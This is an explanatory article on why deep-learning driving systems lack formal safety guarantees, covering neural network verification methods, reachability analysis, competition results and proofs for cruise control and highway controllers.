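# Why deep-learning driving systems have no formal safety guarantee, and what testing can show instead

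## Proof, statistical evidence and test results: three different claims about a driving system

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement in every situation that a stated model of the world allows. Engineers have such proofs for small driving controllers with narrow jobs, such as an adaptive cruise control that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. Nobody has published one for a deep-learning system that drives in ordinary traffic. Deep-learning software is built around a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on examples. The case for the safety of these driving systems rests on measurement instead. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, call for manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, track tests and trials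 on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

People call a driving system "safe" because of a proof, a low accident rate or a test-track run without failures. Each of these supports a different claim, and each claim can be wrong for a different reason.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. The property, or specification, states exactly what the system must always or never do. The environment model contains the equations and assumptions that define how the car, the road and other road users can behave. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run in which the system breaks the specification.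 Engineers write the environment model separately because this makes the assumptions explicit, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of verification as showing that, from every starting state in a given set, a learned controller acting in a given environment produces only runs that satisfy the specification. This is a strong claim mainly because it covers every state in the set, which is usually infinite.

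Take a car that must not hit the car ahead, and let the car ahead stand still, which keeps the algebra short. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the same problem with a stop sign in place of the stationary car. Let x be the position of the moving car, v its speed, and m a point one metre short of the other car's bumper. The specification is that x ≤ m at all times. In the environment model the car brakes at a rate b, accelerates at a rate A, never rolls backwards, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The controller follows one rule. It may always brake, and it may accelerate only when

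$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v).$$

The right-hand side is 2b times the distance the car would cover if it accelerated for the full ε seconds and then braked to a halt. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a decision every tenth of a second, the controller may accelerate only if at least 42.8 metres are available, compared with the 40 metres needed for braking alone.

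The proof assumes that at the start full braking would stop the car in time, or v² ≤ 2b(m − x). If the controller brakes, this remains true because the stopping point does not move. If the controller accelerates, it remains true because the rule allows acceleration only when full braking will still suffice ε seconds later. The condition therefore holds after every decision, and as long as it holds the car cannot pass m. The proof covers every speed and distance that meet the starting condition, and any number of decisions. A computer program called a theorem prover can check each step.

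If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 67 metres to stop. It hits the car in front, though the theorem is still true because it assumes the stronger braking. The proof also takes the stopping point, m, as given. Fulton and colleagues point out that a real car doesn't receive m as an input and has to work it out from raw sensor data. If the car ahead is moving, the model must also assume how hard that car's driver may brake, and the guarantee holds only when that assumption is correct.

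### The same requirement as a rate, and as a test

A statistical claim about the same car would be that, in the conditions of its trial, it runs into the vehicle ahead less than once in ten million kilometres, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were once in ten million kilometres or higher, a record as good as the observed one would occur at most one time in twenty. The claim allows for some crashes and does not specify which situations cause them.

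Statistical evidence from a road trial needs no equations for tyres or other drivers, because the trial involves real ones. It does assume that future driving will resemble the driving in the trial and that the car will stay the same. Fulton and colleagues argue that, under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification must trigger complete recertification. A modified controller also needs a new proof, but rerunning a proof takes computation, while repeating a trial means driving all the kilometres again.

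A test result is a narrower claim still, because it covers only the runs performed. It might record, for example, that a car approaching a stationary dummy at 50 km/h on a dry track stopped 1.4 metres short. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) explain in *Testing Between the Test Cases* why adding runs never turns such results into a guarantee: a disturbance that varies continuously, such as the thickness of fog, has uncountably many settings, and a test campaign covers only finitely many. Even ten thousand passes in scenarios that an engineer picked by hand don't yield an accident rate, because nobody knows how often each scenario comes up on the road.

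A single crash under the conditions in the specification refutes the claim that the car never crashes. Engineers therefore search for failures on purpose, which is called falsification. But Manganaris and colleagues stress that a search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee correctness.

This is not a reason to rank the proof first and the test last, because the track test uses the real brakes, camera and software, including any bugs. One afternoon of testing on a wet track would have exposed the false braking figure in the example above, which checking the algebra could not have done.

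### How a driving system is built

Many times a second, an automated car detects what is around it with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder), predicts where other road users will go, plans a path, and turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The traditional design gives each of these four tasks its own module. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the research, says this design gives every module a clear objective and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. It also says that a detection module may score well on measures that matter little for planning, and that the planner may receive a late or simplified summary that leaves out something the cameras recorded.

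The driving policy is the function that all the modules together compute, turning what the car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. In end-to-end driving, a jointly trained network replaces the modules and maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to control commands. An early example, ALVINN, followed roads at the end of the 1980s using a three-layer network that received images from a front camera. Current systems have much more internal structure. UniAD, a research system from 2023, still contains parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all of them around the final plan. Guan and colleagues count a system as end-to-end if its training ties the parts to the driving objective, however much structure it keeps inside. The structure helps engineers with debugging, and they can check a planned path for collisions before the car follows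 it. It is less useful for a proof, because the system's list of nearby objects is itself the output of a network and may be wrong.

Driving is a closed-loop task, meaning that each action changes what the car senses next. If a policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves to a slightly unusual position, its next camera image is slightly unusual too, and the errors can build up. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, warned that a network trained only on normal driving would easily run off the road for this reason. While collecting data, they disturbed the expert driver's controls for one second in every eight so that the network could also learn from examples of recovery. Ghalan and colleagues calculate that at 20 mph, a steering error of only about 0.84 degrees would take a centred Tesla Model 3 across the 67 centimetres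 between its side and the edge of a 3.5-metre lane in 1.85 seconds.

Closed-loop behavior, in which the car's actions affect what happens next, matters for all three kinds of claim. Researchers often score a policy in open loop, by comparing its planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, and the recording does not change when the policy makes a mistake. The requirement "never hit the car ahead" applies to whole drives. A proof that a network gives an acceptable answer on one image, or on every image in some set, therefore proves that the car meets this requirement only when combined with an argument that links one moment to the next. In the braking example, the condition that stays true after every decision provided that link.

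A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. The definition in the SAE J3016 standard, reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), also includes time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. The draft UN rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under guidance from the University of York, the car must also detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control to a human driver.

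The domain is easy to confuse with the environment model, which expresses the conditions as numerical assumptions for a proof. An ODD might include "urban roads in rain", but a proof needs a number for the braking available in that rain and a bound on what a cyclist may do in it. If the numbers leave out conditions that the ODD's wording allows, the guarantee may not cover the car even when it is inside its domain. Evidence from one domain also does not always apply to another. In simulations by Ghalan and colleagues, a steering network trained only in clear weather kept its lane in fog on a highway, but a network trained only in clear weather for an urban arterial road left its lane in fog.

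### Arguing from code, and from weights

Formal proof has a good record with ordinary software. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), and seL4, the core of an operating system, both have machine-checked proofs of correctness. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the seL4 result as a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Seshia and colleagues write that what is being verified in such projects is "precisely known: it is a C program". Each statement in the program has a fixed meaning. Where the program branches, the person writing the proof takes the branches one at a time and may assume, inside each, the condition that led there. In the same way, the braking proof could assume the inequality in the acceleration case because the controller's rule contains it.

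A trained network offers no such foothold. Chen and colleagues give the standard recipe for training by imitation. The policy is a function f(o; θ) of an observation o, with weights θ, and training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(f(o_i;\theta),\,a_i\big),$$

where a_i is what the expert did on observation o_i and L measures the disagreement. The result is a long list of numbers that makes the total small. A small total is compatible with a large error on any one observation, and it places no direct limit on what f does with observations outside the data. The smallest steering network in the work of Ghalan and colleagues takes a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, which is 7,056 numbers, and passes it through 5,152 units that each do a simple sum and cut off negative results. No unit has the job of representing the gap to the car ahead. No line reads "accelerate only if".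 The engineer who wants to reason by cases must first find out what the cases are.

It is still possible to prove things about a neural network. The network's developer has its weights, which together define an exact function. Using a technique called bound propagation, a verifier can take a whole range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every resulting output. But this proof is a calculation on one particular set of weights, not an argument from a rule that somebody wrote for a reason, so the verifier must repeat it after the network is retrained.

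A second difficulty would remain even if all the car's software were handwritten. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* points out that the correctness of traditional software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas robots act in surroundings that their designers only partly know. The people who verified seL4 could rely on a processor's specification, but there is no specification for how drivers, children and loose dogs behave.

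### The position in 2026

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no theoretical result could guarantee the safety of a deep-network policy. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) found that learned policies came with assurances only "in a statistical sense".

The August 2026 survey by Guan and colleagues, which covers work up to June of that year, reaches much the same conclusion about a far more capable generation of systems. They report that most public papers on end-to-end driving offer measured improvements in safety but no formal guarantee. These improvements include better benchmark scores, training penalties for collisions, emergency braking modules, and planners that account for their own uncertainty. Formal verification of large end-to-end policies remains much less developed than benchmarking. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary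 systems that disclose too little technical detail, and they warn that the published literature may underrepresent the safety validation that companies do in private. Companies that seek approval assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but that evidence can consist entirely of test results.

Existing proofs for end-to-end networks are recent and limited in scope. Ghalan and colleagues call verifying such policies against real driving disturbances "largely unexplored". In September 2026 they published bounds on how far fog, night or low sun can change the steering of four small networks. These networks control only steering, using a single camera, at a constant 20 mph on two simulated roads. The bounds cover every blend between a clear image and its fogged or darkened counterpart, so they include levels of fog that no test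 drive covered. They exclude rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

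## Proofs that work: small controllers on simple driving tasks

A trained network has no written rule like the one in the braking proof, so a verifier has to show by calculation that none of the network's possible outputs leads to a collision. Researchers have done this for small networks that receive a few exact numbers, such as the distance and speed of the car ahead, and return an acceleration. Some of these proofs trace the car's possible motion decision by decision for a few seconds. Others show that the network always follows a driving rule already proved safe, so they cover a trip of any length.

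### Bounding the output of a network

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(2x-1).$$

Here relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier must find a range that contains every possible value of y.

The fastest kind of bound propagation treats every quantity as an interval. As x runs from 0 to 1, so does relu(x). Over the same range, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so relu(2x − 1) runs from 0 to 1. The output y is the difference between two numbers in [0, 1], so it must lie in [−1, 1].

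This bound is correct but loose. The output could reach −1 only if relu(x) = 0 and relu(2x − 1) = 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 0 and 1. The interval calculation includes this impossible case because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

The verifier can recover the true range by splitting the inputs at x = ½, where 2x − 1 changes sign, and keeping y as an expression in x. Below ½, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Above ½, it outputs 2x − 1, so y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 to 0. The true range is therefore [0, 0.5]. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals still give [−0.5, 1] on the upper half.

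Every unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so verifiers avoid splitting where they can. A common alternative is to enclose the bent graph of relu between straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then relu(z) is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) traces these constraints to an early verifier called Planet. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line gives relu(2x − 1) ≤ x, and hence y ≥ x − x = 0. Also, relu(z) is never below z/2, so y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5. These two lines give the exact range without splitting. In a deep network the bounds are rarely exact, because the gaps between the lines and the graph add up from layer to layer, so verifiers combine the lines with some splitting.

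A loose bound can prevent the verifier from proving a network safe, but it never produces a false proof. If y were a steering command and any value below −0.6 were dangerous, the interval method could not rule out a dangerous command, even though the network never outputs a negative number. The verifier would have to report the question as undecided.

### Following the car around the loop

To prove something about a whole drive, a verifier must also link each command to the next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how current tools do this. Differential equations, ẋ = f(x, u), describe the car's motion, where x is the state (positions, speeds and so on) and u is the network's command. The tool starts with a set of states and bounds the network's command over all of them. It then works out every state that the equations can produce from that set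 while a command within those bounds is held for one control period, and uses the result as the starting set for the next round. Together, these sets contain the reachable set, which is every state the car can get into. If none of them contains a forbidden state, the specification holds for every start in the original set, up to the last moment calculated.

These proofs are difficult because overestimates can compound from one step to the next. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre off the centre of its lane, and the controller halves the offset at each step. If e is the offset, the command is u = −e/2 and the new offset is e + u = e/2, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A tool that uses plain intervals leaves out the dependence of u on e. It adds the offset's range, [−1, 1], to the command's range, [−0.5, 0.5], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Each step multiplies the bound by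 1.5, so after ten steps the tool can show only that the car is within 58 metres of the centre, which is too loose to prove that it stays in its lane.

As in the toy network, the solution is to keep the command as an expression in the state instead of reducing it to an interval. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, does this by combining straight-line bounds on the network with polynomial descriptions of the motion. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses shapes called polynomial zonotopes, which keep track of how the variables depend on each other. But some error always remains, and each round starts from a set that the previous round has already enlarged.

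### Cruise control in the 2026 competition

Tran and Xiang report that by 2020 researchers had verified emergency braking and cruise control systems with networks of 50 to 200 neurons. Cruise control has since become a standard exercise in ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. In 2026 four tools attempted up to twelve problems on the same hardware.

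The cruise control problem models each car by its position, speed and acceleration. A car's acceleration approaches the commanded value over roughly half a second, and the model includes a small term for air drag. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. It receives the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed, and it outputs a new acceleration command every tenth of a second.

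The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then receives a constant command to slow down at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

$$D \ge 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 metres.

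All four tools proved that the network meets this requirement from every starting state in those ranges. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.12 seconds but solved a slightly different problem, because it assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it for a tenth of a second. Sasaki and colleagues warn that this assumption can change the result. On a pendulum-control problem, the other three tools proved that the network meets the requirement, but immrax found that the network violates it when updated continuously.

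The cruise control task is also easier than it sounds. The smallest possible starting distance is 79 metres. During the five seconds, the lead car slows from 32 to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 metres. A following car that ignored it and held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 metres, leaving a gap of 67 metres, more than the 52.3 the rule requires. That car would break the rule only after about six and a half seconds. The proof therefore excludes a network that speeds up sharply towards the lead car, but it is little evidence that the network brakes when it has to.

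### Where the same tools struggle

The method can quickly have difficulty with other problems in the competition. The table gives the verdicts and computing times in seconds.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | no result | not proved |
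| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | no result | undecided, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95 | no result | no result | undecided, 7.5 |

The quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, has twelve state variables. Its network must bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, and the analysis covers five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and followed each separately. CORA represented sets differently and took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after its developers shrank the starting range of each position and speed to a hundredth of its original width. An "undecided" result therefore depends on the tool as much as on the controller, since CORA and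 CROWN-Reach had already shown that this controller meets the requirement.

No tool has settled the docking problem. It has only four state variables, the position and velocity of a spacecraft in a plane, and its equations of motion are simple. The specification is that for 40 seconds the speed stays below a limit that shrinks as the craft approaches its target:

$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2+\dot s_y^2} \le 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

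CORA's simulated runs all looked stable, but its reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the requirement, which no other problem in the competition shares. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty. In its worst corner the craft moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so almost any overestimate exceeds the limit. JuliaReach found a proof in seven seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. The cruise control problem leaves a margin of many metres for the tool's errors.

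The way a network is trained can make it faster to verify. The obstacle-avoidance problem has two networks that do the same job, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained one on sets of uncertain states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other.

Progress on these problems is gradual. The 2026 verdicts are essentially the same as those for 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. Every proof in the table holds only up to its time horizon.

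### A proof for a trip of any length

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise control system must be safe however long the trip lasts. Instead of stepping through time, their method starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each situation without choosing among them. A person uses a theorem prover to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that remains true after every decision, like the one in the earlier braking example. The verifier then only has to check whether the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

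If the answer is yes, the unlimited guarantee carries over to the network. The verifier examines the network once and does not have to follow the car's motion, so errors do not build up over time. However, it has to cover every state from which the car can still be kept safe, not just a small box of starting positions. The conditions also involve squares and products of speeds, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues' verifier, NCubeV, replaces the curved conditions with straight-line approximations and then checks every suspected violation against the exact condition.

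*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this method to highway driving. The task comes from a challenge set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods. The challenge supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks.

The model has two cars on one straight lane. Each car is a point with a position, a speed between zero and a maximum, and an acceleration. Both cars have length L, so they collide if the points come closer than L. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment, to any value its engine and brakes allow. The controlled car behind it makes decisions at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. Its brakes may vary in strength but can always deliver a deceleration of at least b, while the front car may brake as hard as B, where B ≥ b.

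Let x and v be the position and speed of the controlled car, and let x_f and v_f be those of the car in front. (Prebet and colleagues write braking as a negative number; b and B here are positive.) The condition for safety is that the controlled car can still stop behind the place where the front car would stop:

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + L < x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 4 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and L = 5 metres, the controlled car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 90, so the two points must be more than 27.5 metres apart. Comparing the present positions and the stopping positions is enough because the front car brakes at least as hard as the car behind it. Under full braking, the gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

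The controlled car may always brake. It may choose another acceleration a only if it could still stop in time after keeping that acceleration for T seconds, which adds a term to the left-hand side:

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{a}{2}T^2 + Tv\right).$$

This is the same allowance as in the earlier rule for a stationary car, except that the place where the front car would stop replaces the fixed point m. At 30 m/s, a car that holds its speed for another tenth of a second needs 3 more metres. A separate clause covers a car that will stop before its next decision.

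Prebet and colleagues proved that if the condition holds at the start and the controller follows the rule, the cars never collide, no matter how many decisions the controller makes. They proved a corresponding result for a controlled car with another car behind it. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the main argument for the car behind in about 15 seconds, using about 21,000 elementary steps. The theorem leaves b, B, T, L and the speed limit as symbols, so it applies to any values that fit the assumptions.

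### Two trained networks that fail the check

The theorem covers every controller that follows the rule, so Prebet and colleagues then asked whether a trained network follows it. A network for highway driving has three outputs, for braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest output. Because braking is always allowed, the verifier only has to search for states that satisfy the safety condition but where the car would hold its speed or accelerate when the rule requires braking.

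They trained a network with the simulator's standard settings, changing only the set of actions. The network had two layers of 256 units, according to the slides that Prebet and colleagues presented in June 2025, and it did not crash in 1,000 simulated drives. NCubeV then ran on it for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions, which are blocks of input space where the network breaks the rule.

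Breaking the rule does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the rule guards against the worst the front car could do, which may not happen. To find actual collisions, Prebet and colleagues started simulated drives from a representative input in each region. With the simulator's ordinary traffic, they recorded 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When they made the front car brake hard, they recorded 3,593. These figures are not accident rates and cannot be compared with the 1,000 ordinary drives, because the verifier selected the starting points.

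Prebet and colleagues ran another 1,000 drives, all from starts in which a crash was avoidable. In each drive, the front car performed an emergency stop and the controlled car's brakes were at their guaranteed minimum. The car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of the drives.

They trace the failure to the simulator. It moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula physicists devised to study traffic jams, and cars that follow it rarely brake hard. During training, the network hardly ever encountered a front car making an emergency stop, so it did not learn to leave room for one. The simulator also gave the network full braking power every time, although the specification guarantees only b, and it seems to have started its drives from a small part of the possible situations. Teuber and colleagues had found a similar weakness in a network that steered a simulated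 zeppelin. It performed very well on average, but unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail in large parts of its input space, and only the verification revealed this.

Prebet and colleagues designed the second network to improve on the first. They made it much smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. They also simplified the task by assuming that the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s². During training, the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, and four fifths of the drives started in states where a crash was avoidable. In 1,000 test drives behind a braking car, the network had no crashes.

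It also failed the check. In 1.9 hours, NCubeV found 11,059 counterexample regions, this time for traffic of two to five cars. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. A thousand earlier test drives in the same simulator had produced no crashes because they only sampled the possible starting situations, while the verifier covered all of them.

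The proved rule was still useful, because a program can enforce it while the car drives. Prebet and colleagues tested two such programs with the 512-unit network: a monitor that replaced any forbidden action with braking, and a shield that replaced it with the allowed action the network rated highest. Both reduced the crash rate behind a braking car from 99.6 per cent to zero. In ordinary traffic, the shield left the network's average driving score unchanged at 17.63, and the monitor lowered it to 16.72. The shield is designed to intervene only while the surroundings behave as the model assumes. The simulator departed from the model so often that this test would have switched the shield off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed the test. They also widened its speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

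### When the model and the simulator disagree

Those departures, which Prebet and colleagues call the model-to-simulation gap, were a main finding of the study. One of them concerns the meaning of "brake". In the written specification, braking always slows the car down unless it has already stopped. In the networks supplied with the challenge, braking lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking changes the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. The theorem therefore did not apply to the supplied networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own.

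Another apparent contradiction of the theorem came from the simulator's arithmetic. Of the 32-unit network's crashes, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car still happened when the controlled car made an emergency stop from the beginning, which is impossible according to the proof. The model describes continuous motion, but the simulator moves each car in small steps, a technique called Euler approximation. If each step uses the speed at its start, a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² travels 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred, instead of the true 40. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the impossible crashes disappeared, but nearly all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

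They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They concede that blaming the simulator was partly a choice. The challenge came with a written specification, so they could treat the specification as correct and the program as wrong. Without such a document, nobody can say whether the simulator describes the intended car. Nobody in this study measured the front car's maximum braking, B, on a real vehicle.

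### A network that passes

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, used the same kind of check to prove two cruise control networks safe for unlimited time. Each has 256 units, and the one that chooses from a continuous range of accelerations has more than 12,000 parameters. Checking that network with NCubeV took about two minutes, or nine minutes when the proof also had to allow for errors in the network's output.

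Those errors matter because a proof normally treats a network's calculations as exact, whereas a chip rounds every number. The control envelope from the 2024 work counted a state as safe if braking at exactly the maximum rate would just avoid a collision, so the slightest shortfall in braking would invalidate the guarantee. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert added some slack to the envelope and proved it again. They then showed that the network stays safe even if its commanded acceleration is off by as much as 1.0, and generated code for a chip whose rounding errors stay within that limit.

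In this physical model, which comes from the 2024 work, the car ahead drives at a constant speed. Following such a car is much easier than being ready for an emergency stop at any moment, as the highway study requires. The unlimited proof succeeded with the predictable car, while both highway networks failed with the unpredictable one. The two studies also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the different results.

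### What made these tasks provable

All of these problems have few state variables. Two cars in one lane need only a position, a speed and perhaps an acceleration each. The largest problem in the competition table has twelve variables; one tool took an hour on it, and another returned no verdict. The networks are also small, and none in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons.

The proofs rely on an agreed set of equations for how the cars move, which leave out tyre slip and hills. The other driver can accelerate and brake but cannot change lanes or turn across the road.

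The requirement, "Keep at least 10 + 1.4v behind the car ahead", fits on one line, and a computer can check it directly against a set of positions and speeds. But a short requirement does not ensure success, as the docking problem shows.

Finally, the sensing is perfect. The cruise control network receives the true distance to the car ahead, and the highway networks receive the true positions and speeds of up to five cars. A proof can allow for some sensor error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that a simulated robot in a corridor with positions from 0 to 100 remains safe even if its distance reading and its speed are each wrong by up to 0.25. But their proof assumes that limit, and for a real car someone would first have to establish that the distance reading is never off by more than the proof allows.

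## Scale and sensor input: where proofs stop short of cameras and large networks

The cruise control networks received the distance to the car ahead as an exact number. A network that works from a camera image has thousands of inputs and usually many more units, so a proof takes longer to compute. Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would still have to define the set of images that the proof should cover. A range of distances is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to define such a set for most of what a camera sees on a road. Researchers disagree about whether computation or definition is the main difficulty.

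### Why exact verification is hard

Once a verifier has determined whether each relu unit outputs zero or passes its input on, the network reduces to a linear function, and checking whether a linear function can cross a limit is quick. Bound propagation can often determine this for many of the units. The verifier may have to split each remaining unit into two cases, as in the toy network, so ten undecided units can give up to 1,024 cases and thirty can give more than a billion. Verifiers split only where necessary, but in the worst case they still have to check nearly all of the cases.

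Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given set of inputs is NP-complete, so there is probably no general shortcut. A proposed answer is quick to check, because once the state of each unit is given, only the linear calculation is left. But nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would solve all the others quickly too.

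To see why finding the answer is hard, one can turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used such networks as test problems for VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain, a puzzle with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden units. One encoding of that size writes true as 1 and false as 0 and gives the example clause the unit

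$$\mathrm{relu}(b-a-c),$$

which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which would be neither true nor false. To exclude them, the second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) over all the variables. This is the toy network from the previous section, and between 0 and 1 it equals zero only at the two ends. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every relu network would be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

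This is a result about the worst case. In 2025 three tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP problems concern a single pass through a network, with no car and no sequence of decisions. The main track had 2,699 problems in 2025. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, led from the University of Illinois, decided 2,575, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That total somewhat overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the problems involved networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The table shows the same tool's results on a selection of tasks from the main track and the competition's second track.

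| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
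| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool decided every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves few units undecided. The transformer problems let every pixel change by 1/255, or one brightness step, and transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The team that proposed the transformer problems had also removed the easy ones.

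The traffic-sign results show that a proof can fail because the network misclassifies some of the altered images, in which case more computing power for the proof would not help. The best of the three networks classified 96 per cent of German test images correctly. Each network had fifteen problems, made from three images and five sizes of pixel change. Only two of the 45 problems stayed undecided, and at least seven of the nine with the smallest change have a counterexample.

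α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University had built in two months with an AI coding agent. A new set of problems that year came from image classifiers whose developer, Konstantin Kaulen, had trained them to be easy to certify. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six networks, and 2,994 of them timed out. For one network the share was 14 per cent.

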